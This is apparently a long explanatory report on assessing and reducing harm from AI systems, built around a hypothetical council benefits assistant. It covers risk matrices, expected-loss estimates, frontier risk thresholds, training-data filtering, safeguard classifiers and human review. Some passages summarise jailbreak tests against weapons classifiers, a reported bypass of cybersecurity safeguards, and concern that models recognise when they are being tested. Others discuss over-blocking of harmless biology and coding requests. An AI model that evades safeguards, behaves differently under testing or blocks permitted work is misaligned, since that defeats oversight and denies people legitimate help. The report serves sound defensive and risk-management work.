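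Front-line staff notice different problems. In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed a prototype AI tool through workshops with 27 people, then observed 24 social service practitioners using it with real case data. These sessions pointed to risks to clients' safety and to practitioners' skills. The second risk also applies to the council, because phone staff who rely on the assistant may forget the rules and stop noticing its mistakes. The workshops shaped the prototype from the start, but the trial led to guidelines rather than a documented change to a product on sale.

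### Objections to participation

Critics call participation a token exercise when a company invites people and then ignores them, and there is evidence that this happens. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Only 11% of those surveyed had involved affected people who were not users, although 32% said that their system affected such people. One interviewee described pressure to get the answers that management wanted. The interviewees' organisations generally set a system's objectives from above, and none of the ten had worked them out with users or other affected people.

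The interviewees were probably more interested in participation than most of their colleagues, so ordinary practice may be worse. A firm can make token participation easier to spot by publishing each recommendation participants make, along with its response and reasons. Publication doesn't force the firm to accept any recommendation, so it also helps to let participants make at least one decision themselves.

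Financial and legal arguments may persuade managers when ethical ones do not. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems, using published literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners. They found six kinds of reason, including cost, legal concerns, technical difficulties, and feedback from affected people and others. A charity that wants a firm to drop a feature might therefore do well to mention the compensation claims it could lead to.

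A dozen claimants also cannot represent everyone in the area, and those who come to a meeting probably have more time and confidence than those who don't. This matters a lot if the team wants to know how common a problem is, but much less if it wants to know whether the problem exists. If one person describes being too anxious to open a letter, the team can add that problem to its list. The team should therefore choose participants who differ from one another, and offer phone calls or home visits to people who would never attend a workshop. It will still miss harms to groups it doesn't reach.

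Input often comes too late to matter much. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, the most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%). By that stage, a team has usually settled the system's purpose and main features. Late comments can still lead the team to improve a warning or add a phone number, and in Amsterdam they eventually helped to end a project. But a claimant who thinks the council should spend the money on advisers instead needs to say so before it orders a chatbot. The five-person firm comes in after the council has decided to buy something, so it may already be too late to raise that objection.

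### Harm lists written by AI

A language model can list plausible harms in seconds, and a busy team may stop there. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) compared AI-generated risks with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed for companion chatbots. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched any from the AI systems, so a team that used only the AI's list would have missed more than half of what the practitioners listed.

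AI-generated risks were a more useful starting point than practitioners' risks. Eleven teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, read a set of risks and then brainstormed their own. The six teams that read AI-generated risks came up with an average of 21.1 each, against 15.6 for the five that read practitioners' risks. Both groups found the same number of immediate risks, so the difference was entirely in knock-on effects. The experiment was small, and a longer list may contain more risks that are not worth acting on. Zhou and colleagues say that nobody should submit the tool's output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real people.

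AI seems to help teams find risks less when the subject is specialised. In ten workshops with 54 participants, Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without an AI assistant. For a companion chatbot, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Expert raters judged the risks from the AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe, but no more novel. For a system that allocates donated kidneys, teams with AI listed 46 risks and teams without it listed 42, and quality differed little. Benefit rules are probably closer to the kidney case, because a team needs to know the subject well to see what is missing.

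The risks people thought of themselves also tended to be broader and longer-term, while the AI mostly suggested weaknesses in the model. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". It makes sense for claimants and staff to make their own list first and then use AI to look for gaps, as many participants preferred. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats an AI tool for hazard analysis as a safety risk and applies STPA to the tool itself.

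### Harms that still go unnoticed

These methods work best for harms that someone can picture as an event. They are worse at finding slow changes, such as phone staff losing their skills or residents losing trust in the council. Dong and colleagues point out that people who distrust a welfare AI system may become less likely to apply. Workshops about a single product can also miss its combined effect with other services.

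The easiest person to overlook is someone the assistant wrongly tells that she doesn't qualify for a benefit. She doesn't complain or appear in an incident database, and the firm won't meet her at a workshop for claimants because she never becomes one. A welfare rights charity may know people like her, since some people who come for help with debt turn out to have missed a benefit for years. The firm could pay the charity to test the assistant on a few dozen of these cases, with names removed, and count how often it wrongly says that someone doesn't qualify.

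## Estimating likelihood and severity

Testing the assistant on a charity's old cases would show the firm how often the assistant wrongly turns people away. To decide whether to fix that error first or work on something else in the register, such as wrong appeal deadlines, the team would still have to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, either with scores or with probabilities and amounts.

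### Scores from 1 to 5

The UK government toolkit uses scores. Its impact levels cover downtime, staff turnover, media coverage and other kinds of damage, but the two scales measured in money are the most relevant here.

| Score | Likelihood | Financial loss to the organisation | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 | £1,000 to £5,000 |
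| 3 | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5,000 to £20,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million | £20,000 to £100,000 |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million | Over £100,000 |

The team multiplies the likelihood score by the impact score, which gives a result between 1 and 25. If a risk could have several outcomes, the team can weight them or use the worst one. For damage that can't be quantified, such as lost public trust, the toolkit recommends agreeing on a score with experts and other relevant people.

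Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a council faces a 4% chance of losing £50 million and a 90% chance of losing £20,000. The first risk scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the second scores 5 × 2 = 10, so the second looks twice as serious. But the expected loss (probability multiplied by amount) is £2 million for the first and £18,000 for the second.

The top level of the severity scale has no ceiling, so losses of £1.1 million and £50 million both score 5. Scores also don't rise in proportion to losses. Level 4 scores twice as high as level 2, but the smallest loss at level 4 is 20 times the smallest loss at level 2.

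Likelihood scores have a similar problem with harms that happen several times a year. The toolkit gives no period for its percentages, so suppose the team uses a year. The firm expected 50 wrong appeal deadlines a year before it added the checked table, and two afterwards. The chance of at least one wrong deadline is almost 100% in the first case and about 86% in the second, so both score 5, even though the table prevents 96% of the errors.

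The score also depends on whether the team counts the loss per person or in total. The toolkit labels a loss under £1,000 "negligible", which would include a £400 loss to one claimant. If 200 claimants lose £400 each, the combined loss is £80,000, which counts as "major". The toolkit doesn't specify which figure to use. For a harm that is almost certain to happen, the overall score would be 5 using the loss per person and 20 using the combined loss. The team should probably score the combined loss and write the loss per person beside it, because £400 is a lot of money to someone waiting for a benefit payment.

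### Arguments about risk matrices

A risk matrix ranks risks on a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, usually coloured from green to red. Scoring likelihood and impact on five-point scales and multiplying the two scores produces the same kind of ranking.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems with these methods. One of the most basic is that the scores are only ranks. Like finishing positions in a race, they give the order but not the size of the gaps, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

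Krisper repeats a fuel-leak example from Tony Cox, a leading critic of risk matrices. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would arguably rate as a medium risk and the second as a high one. But the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

The same objection applies to the multiplied scores in failure modes and effects analysis. Krisper adds that a failure can get a much lower score because it is easy to detect, even though the hazard is the same. This criticism seems only partly right, since detection reduces harm if someone acts in time. But finding a wrong deadline in the logs on Monday does not help a claimant whose appeal was due the previous Friday.

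Vague labels also cause problems. In a car safety standard that Krisper examines, one exposure level covers situations that arise a few times a year and the next covers those that arise once a month or more, so it is unclear which level applies to a situation that arises six times a year. Lowering the final rating by one step can halve the development work, which gives a team with a deadline a good reason to argue for the lower exposure level.

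In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox says risk matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together, but "worse than useless" when one rises as the other falls. Cox warns that the second pattern may be common. The benefits assistant fits it, because the assistant will make many small errors and may one day make a disastrous one.

A search for published studies showing that risk matrices improve decisions found none, according to a paper summarised in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine. This doesn't show that teams would decide better without a matrix, particularly if they would otherwise make no estimate at all.

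The case for keeping matrices is mostly practical. Talbot (2018) considers them very effective for getting quick workshop results and presenting data, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot also points out that Cox's article concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgments behind them, not that they should abolish them.

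Krisper would replace matrices entirely with ranges and probabilities. That is better where a team has the data, but claimants and phone staff can discuss whether something is "likely" much more easily than they can discuss probability distributions. The firm could sort its first list by score, then write an actual estimate beside each score. It should also review every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its total score.

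### An expected loss for the benefits assistant

Suppose the assistant gives 200,000 answers a year and 2% of them are wrong. Claimants act on 5% of the wrong answers, and lose an average of £400 each time. These figures are invented, but the method works with real ones:

1. 200,000 answers × 2% = 4,000 wrong answers
2. 4,000 wrong answers × 5% = 200 claimants who lose money
3. 200 claimants × £400 = £80,000 a year

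The team can measure the error rate by testing and could roughly estimate the typical loss from a charity's case files, but its figure for the share of wrong answers that claimants act on is close to a guess. If that share is 1%, the expected loss falls to £16,000, and if it is 10%, the loss rises to £160,000. The team should report this range along with the £80,000. To narrow the range, the firm could phone a hundred people who used a trial version and ask what they did with the answer.

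Krisper recommends using simulation to vary all the inputs at once. The team gives each input a plausible range, and a computer picks a random value from each range and multiplies the values. After thousands of repetitions, the team can estimate how likely the year's loss is to exceed any amount. The council can compare this probability with a limit it set in advance, such as no more than a 10% chance of losses above £150,000.

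Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives an accurate estimate only if the two are unrelated. Suppose a tenth of the questions come from people with complicated circumstances, and the assistant gets 11% of these wrong but only 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%. Suppose also that a wrong answer costs people with complicated circumstances £1,300 and everyone else £300, an average of £400 across all the questions. The expected loss is then £170,000, more than double the first estimate, because over half of the errors affect the people who lose the most from them.

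Models of much larger AI risks have the same weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. Checking each pair of inputs for dependence quickly becomes laborious, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

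### Who bears the average loss

An expected loss of £80,000 averages 40p per answer, but most claimants lose nothing. Of the 200 who lose money, 190 might lose £100 each and ten might lose £6,100 each, which also comes to £80,000. Those ten could end up in rent arrears or lose their homes, and the £80,000 covers only the missing payments.

The assistant's benefits and losses also fall on different people. If it saves the council £120,000 a year in staff time and claimants lose £80,000, the benefits exceed the losses by £40,000, but the council keeps all the savings. Some courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected harm when deciding whether someone was negligent, but a council should also ask whether the claimants have agreed to this arrangement or will get their money back.

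The register should therefore include the expected total loss, the largest plausible loss to one person, and the number of people affected. The council can then set a separate limit on each. For example, it might tolerate £80,000 of small, temporary losses that it can refund, but no evictions.

### Numerical limits for the most capable models

Frontier safety frameworks set capability thresholds but mostly don't specify how much harm a company would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 0% for expressing risk tolerance in numbers. In that framework, the company promised to act when a model might pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", but never defined the term.

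*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a company's risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the company could instead set a maximum probability for a described event, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

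Developers can't observe such a probability directly, so the proposal translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a warning sign, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get past them. The developer pairs the two, so that if the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. If it can't, development stops until it can.

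In the researchers' fictional example, the risk tolerance is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must protect it from theft to a specified security level. A risk model connects the tolerance, the score and the security level, so choosing any two determines the third. A company that wants to accept less risk must either strengthen its security or hold back models at a lower level of capability.

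A limit on expected loss alone, meaning probability multiplied by severity, would treat very different dangers as equal. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 0.01% chance of losing $50 billion both have an expected loss of $5 million. A developer could distinguish between them by setting a separate maximum probability for each level of severity.

Regulators in older industries set numerical limits on risk. Campos and colleagues cite the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe a US nuclear limit of one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Campos and colleagues think public authorities should set limits for AI too, and that until they do, companies should publish their own risk tolerances and consult the public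 about them. This would be a clear improvement, though companies have an interest in setting themselves lenient limits.

A risk limit also needs a fixed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that many companies assess only the additional risk from a new model, sometimes compared with their previous model or a competitor's. Each release can then look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

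### A limit applied to cyberattacks and biology

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to put different companies' thresholds on a common scale. Their calculation resembles the one for the benefits assistant. For each type of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage from each success, then subtracted the harm expected without AI.

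If anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a public interface, it would cause an estimated $67.9 billion a year in additional harm. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

The researchers acknowledge that these figures are rough. Their estimate scales with worldwide cybercrime losses, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and left out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas 73% of their total comes from phishing and other common attacks. Their conclusion that public access would cause more than $1 billion in damage holds across the range of cybercrime losses, but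 it could still be wrong if their other assumptions are.

Perhaps for this reason, the proposed trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figure. Companies would add safeguards once a model can sometimes complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, while earlier models never did. Even this measurement is imprecise, since two successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 3% and 56%. Indicators can also become useless quickly. The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, so the 60% level in the 2025 example no longer distinguishes between leading models.

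For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too limited to give a number. An attacker would have to succeed at every stage, from choosing an agent to releasing it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If someone has only a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work, perfect advice on everything else can't raise the overall chance above 1%. Breaking the calculation into stages also shows which evidence is missing. Most existing tests measure whether a model provides useful information, and there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with preparing or spreading an agent.

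### Where the numbers come from

Jackson and colleagues divide the evidence for risk estimates into tests, historical records and expert judgement. All three can work fairly well for the benefits assistant because it makes frequent, countable errors. They are much less reliable for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Tests measure common errors well but are less precise for rarer ones. The firm's estimate of two wrong deadlines a year rests on a single error in 5,000 test answers. By the usual statistical standard, that result is consistent with up to about 11 a year, slightly above the council's tolerance of ten. The team could find out whether the rate is within that tolerance by running a few thousand more test questions. But showing by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

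Aviation and nuclear engineers get around this by breaking an accident down into smaller failures and estimating the chance of each. Jackson and colleagues consider this method a poor fit for general-purpose AI because it depends on knowing in advance how the system can fail. Experts at their workshop also worried that models can recognise when someone is testing them. A test can show that a model can help with an attack, but not how many people will try one.

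Incident records cover what people actually do, including things no tester thought of. However, they miss unreported harms and often don't show what the AI contributed. Estimating how much harm would occur without AI is also becoming harder, because attackers increasingly use it in ways that leave no trace. A council can make this estimate more easily, by comparing its late appeals before and after it introduces the assistant.

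Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps. In a Delphi survey, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest using this method to find out which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. But few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger, and experts struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents to start from.

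Some researchers use language models to imitate experts, which is much cheaper than consulting real ones. Jackson and colleagues report that the models' estimates can correlate well with human estimates, but nobody has yet shown that the method is accurate for AI risks. Using an AI model to estimate the dangers of AI models is also circular.

Nobody can check estimates of unprecedented disasters against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of flood records, but there is no such record for AI-enabled catastrophes, and waiting for one would mean waiting for the disasters the estimates are meant to help prevent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that there is no widely accepted way to decide when a risk becomes intolerable, so even a perfect estimate would not settle whether to release an AI model.

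Researchers can test whether a conclusion depends on a doubtful input by changing that input and repeating the calculation. They can also build several models with different assumptions. If the models' estimates of total harm differ, but one safeguard prevents more harm than another in every model, a developer has good reason to start with that safeguard.

Using the same models to show that a system is safe is much harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that covers only some possible scenarios tends to underestimate total risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models therefore requires a safety margin below the limit, to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in an AI model's abilities. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave this margin out.

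## Measures that make harm less likely

Once a team has estimated a risk, it has to choose how to reduce it. Safety engineers consider the options in a set order, starting with removing the danger and ending with asking people to be careful.

The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a workplace safety guide from the US public health agency, has five levels: eliminate the hazard, replace it with something safer, put a barrier between it and the worker, change how people work, and give them protective equipment. The top three rank higher because they need little human action. A guard on a saw, for example, protects even a tired worker. The bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors, since equipment such as gloves protects only people who remember to wear it.

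AI developers have a similar range of options:

| Measure, strongest first | In the benefits assistant | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the dangerous function out | The assistant doesn't handle appeals | Nobody adding the function later |
| Restrict what the system can reach | It can't open or change claimants' records | Correct access settings |
| Change its data or training | The firm deletes expired rules from the library | Finding all the bad material |
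| Filter inputs and outputs | Software holds back any date that isn't in the official table | The filter recognising the error |
| Require human approval | An adviser reads each answer about appeals before it goes out | The adviser having the time and knowledge to spot mistakes |
| Warn users | A notice tells claimants to check the date in their letter | Claimants reading the notice and acting on it |

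The order of the second and third rows is debatable. Ziosi and colleagues put changes to training data first among AI measures because they come closest to what product engineers call inherently safe design. But the effects of training are harder to verify than an access setting, which a team can check in minutes. An assistant with no access to claimants' records also can't change them, whatever the model generates.

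The CDC adds that elimination and replacement are often simplest and cheapest at the design stage and hardest to fit into an existing process. The firm can leave appeals out before the sale by changing a line in the specification, but doing so afterwards would take away something the council had paid for.

Published advice on AI contains far more procedures than design changes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collected 831 proposed measures from 13 documents. Operational processes such as testing and monitoring made up 36% of them, while technical and security controls made up 12%. These counts don't show which measures matter most or how many organisations use them, but a team choosing from such lists may overlook the measures at the top of the hierarchy.

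### Why warnings rank last

A warning leaves the fault in place and makes the user responsible for avoiding it. If the assistant displays "Please check important dates", the message helps a claimant only if she notices it, realises that it applies to her answer, knows where to find the correct date, and looks it up in time. If 80% of the people who reach each step complete it, the warning protects about 41% of claimants.

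It may also be least effective where people most need it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people use a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right one. Scepticism and digital literacy helped, but a council can't expect every claimant to have either.

Warnings are still worth including because they require few resources and sometimes nothing else is available. The CDC takes the same view of protective equipment, which employers must provide while they are developing better controls or when no other control will work.

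### Narrowing what the system does

A developer can limit what a system does by leaving out a function, or by detecting requests on a subject and refusing or redirecting them. People with good reasons to ask then lose the function too.

When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because the model could have given significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It sent blocked questions to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the rules that separate harmless questions from dangerous ones and retrained the software that applies them. In the company's tests across its products, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model.

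The result suggests that most of the original blocking was unnecessary, at least once the company had time to define more precisely what to block. It doesn't show how much harm either version prevented. Anthropic argues that the alternative to the original blocking was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Professional biology research and drug development remain blocked, though some researchers can get broader access to Anthropic's models through a verification programme.

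Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on US food benefits, suggests that limiting a benefits assistant to the subjects its model handles well would help less than one might hope. Policy experts validated the marking criteria, and the published breakdown covers 12 models and 230 questions. The models averaged 61% on questions about using benefits and 56% on questions about reporting a change of circumstances, so dropping the weaker subject would barely raise the overall score. Scores on narrower topics ranged from 41% to 86%, but those two extremes are based on only three and two questions.

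The experts noticed that models struggled with local office procedures, recent rule changes, and questions that combined several rules. The firm could base the assistant's limits on these weaknesses. For example, the assistant could refer claimants to staff whenever a rule had changed in the past three months.

### Filtering training data

Developers can also remove text on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch. They trained some models on all the text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8% to 9% of documents. In a milder version, a classifier (a small AI system that sorts text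 into categories) rechecked some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about the removed subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap largely persisted even after they trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so filtering offers less protection if a model can search the web. Adding a safeguard after training helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood every attack the researchers tried.

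The main drawback of removing a dangerous subject from training data is that this also removes its legitimate uses and may damage neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to limit this damage by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams with no noticeable loss on tests of other subjects, although their predictions of biology text got slightly worse.

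*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed the model away from the unwanted material. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model's medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at the largest scale.

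Ziosi and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work for complex knowledge, such as science, but not for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Filtering wouldn't stop a model from inventing appeal dates either, and the benefits firm doesn't train the model. But the firm controls its rule library, and deleting an expired rule is safer than labelling it "out of date", because the model may still use it.

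### Classifiers that check requests and answers

Classifiers can also check a model's conversations as they happen. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the model's answer and can stop it. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic's first version of these classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

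*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the method, in which Anthropic's researchers cut computation 40-fold compared with running one strong classifier on every exchange. The system blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first check, which takes very little computation, screens every exchange using signals from inside the model. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger check, so the first check can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

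To test the safeguard, people spent over 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Some answers may still have gotten through, because a method that worked on only some of the questions didn't count as a complete success. Anthropic was also testing its own product, so this wasn't an independent evaluation.

The researchers ran the system on real traffic, without blocking anything, to measure how it would affect users. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first version. For the benefits assistant, which receives 200,000 questions a year, that would mean 100 refusals a year instead of 760.

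*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When researchers at Amazon found a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often.

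A weapons classifier can learn to recognise a forbidden subject, but wrong appeal dates are harder to catch this way because they look like correct ones. The benefits firm therefore needs a filter that checks answers against a reliable source.

### Human approval

With human approval, a person reads each proposed answer or action and can correct or reject it. If an adviser spent two minutes on each of the assistant's 200,000 answers, the work would take about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. Claimants would also have to wait for answers, including at night. The council could reduce the work by requiring approval only for appeals and other questions where a mistake could deprive someone of months of income.

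The best evidence for a service like this one comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

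Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own and 76% with the most accurate chatbots. But they were poor at catching the chatbots' mistakes. Wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions, the ones they did best on when working alone. They also rejected good advice, and got 35% of the hardest questions wrong even when they saw only correct suggestions.

An adviser with a rulebook might do better than the caseworkers, who weren't supposed to look anything up. But professional knowledge alone doesn't seem to be enough. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted.

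Reviewers do better when the evidence is easy to find. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that gives reviewers citations as they check debt cases. Those who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the legal time limit, and they worked 24% to 34% faster. The council could copy this by showing its adviser the relevant rule beside each draft answer.

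### Combining measures

Each of these safeguards misses something, so developers use several together, an approach known as defence in depth. This is less effective when the safeguards miss the same things.

Suppose a filter and an adviser each miss 10% of wrong answers. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, the filter misses 100. If the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, the adviser misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of the wrong answers reach claimants. But if the adviser misses half of what the filter missed, 50 get through, or 5%. That is still fewer than with the filter alone, but five times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

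Testing the adviser separately would not reveal the problem, because an adviser who misses 50 of those 100 errors and 50 of the other 900 still has an overall miss rate of 10%. The team has to give both the same set of wrong answers and count how many they both miss.

False alarms add up too. If the filter and the adviser each wrongly hold back 2% of good answers, independently of each other, claimants lose almost 4% of good answers.

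Safeguards tend to fail together when they rely on the same source. If the filter and the adviser both consult a table that lists last year's deadline, both will approve the wrong date. Safeguards can also miss the same kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

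An answer about appeals could give the right deadline but leave out the exception for people in hospital. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested five kinds of remedy for AI checkers that overlook omissions, and none made them reliable enough. In a study it cites, doctors also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. Adding a human adviser to an AI filter may therefore help more than adding a second AI filter.

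A drafter and a reviewer can also fail together when the reviewer expects good drafts and so checks less. In an experiment reported in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 30% of drafts were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, all 40 reviews included at least one lookup. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included none. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it.

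The same work gives a rule for when a team can safely stop reviewing. The team divides three by the highest acceptable error rate, then must check that many answers without finding an error. For the council's limit of one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers, the team would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

A two-stage classifier like Anthropic's doesn't provide this kind of double protection. *Exstill* points out that the strong check runs only on what the cheap one flags, so it can't catch anything the cheap one misses. The arrangement saves money and avoids false alarms, but a developer still needs another safeguard for those misses.

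### Checking the benefits assistant's answers

Suppose the firm adds software that checks each draft answer before a claimant sees it. The software looks for an official rule that supports each date, amount and condition in the draft. If it finds a conflict or no matching rule, it withholds the answer and gives the claimant the council's phone number.

If this cuts wrong answers from 4,000 to 2,000 a year and nothing else changes, the expected loss falls from £80,000 to £40,000.

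The halving is an assumption, and the available evidence suggests it is possible but not automatic. The people checking debt cases came close to it or exceeded it on some points. In the food benefits test, web search alone raised the models' average score only from 28.2% to 32.7%. Letting the models ask follow-up questions raised it to 52.7%, and the two together raised it to 58.4%. The assistant may therefore need to ask about a claimant's circumstances before it can tell which rule to check.

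A check that halves the number of errors halves the loss only if it catches costly errors at the same rate as cheap ones. In the earlier example where errors in complicated cases cost more, the expected loss was £170,000. If the check caught all 1,800 errors in simple cases but only 200 of the 2,200 in complicated ones, it would halve the number of errors but reduce the loss by less than a quarter, to £130,000.

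The check also costs money. Suppose it holds back 6,000 answers a year, 2,000 of them wrong and 4,000 right, and each leads to a phone call that costs the council £5. The council then pays £30,000 to save claimants £40,000. That seems worth paying, but a council looking only at its own budget would count the £30,000 and leave out what claimants save.

### Blocked users and displaced harm

Those 4,000 correct answers illustrate a common objection to safeguards, that they get in the way of legitimate use. The objection is strongest when users can't tell what has happened. Anthropic initially hid a Fable 5 safeguard that restricted the development of advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms. Blocking can also interfere with safety research. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*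 notes that outside testers can't get a stable measurement of Fable 5 because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time.

How many harmless questions a safeguard can acceptably block depends on the harm it prevents. Blocking many is easier to defend when one dangerous answer could contribute to a biological attack than when it could delay a payment. In either case, people should know that the system has refused their request and have another way to get help.

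A safeguard may also fail to prevent harm because people use another system instead. After the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Blocking those requests in Fable 5 alone would have prevented little harm. This reasoning applies much less to abilities that only the most advanced models have, because a blocked user would have no equivalent system to use.

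A well-meant restriction on the benefits assistant could cause harm by sending claimants to a less accurate source. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of appeal questions wrong and a general chatbot gets 25% wrong. If the firm removes appeals from the assistant and more than one in five of the people affected ask the chatbot instead, claimants will get more wrong answers, even if everyone else gets a correct answer from staff. Before removing appeals, the firm should find out whether the council can answer the calls about them.

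## Limiting harm once something goes wrong

With the new check in place, the benefits assistant still gives 2,000 wrong answers a year, and about 100 claimants lose an average of £400 each by acting on them. The firm and the council can reduce that loss further by preparing for errors that get past every safeguard.

Four things largely determine how bad a failure becomes once it has started, and each calls for different measures.

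| What makes the harm worse | Measures | In the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| More people exposed | Release in stages | A new version answers 5% of questions at first |
| A longer failure | Alarm levels, rollback, shutdown | The firm restores last week's version |
| Wider permissions | Caps on actions and spending | The assistant can't withdraw a claim by itself |
| Lasting effects | Correction notices, complaints, compensation | The council accepts a late appeal |

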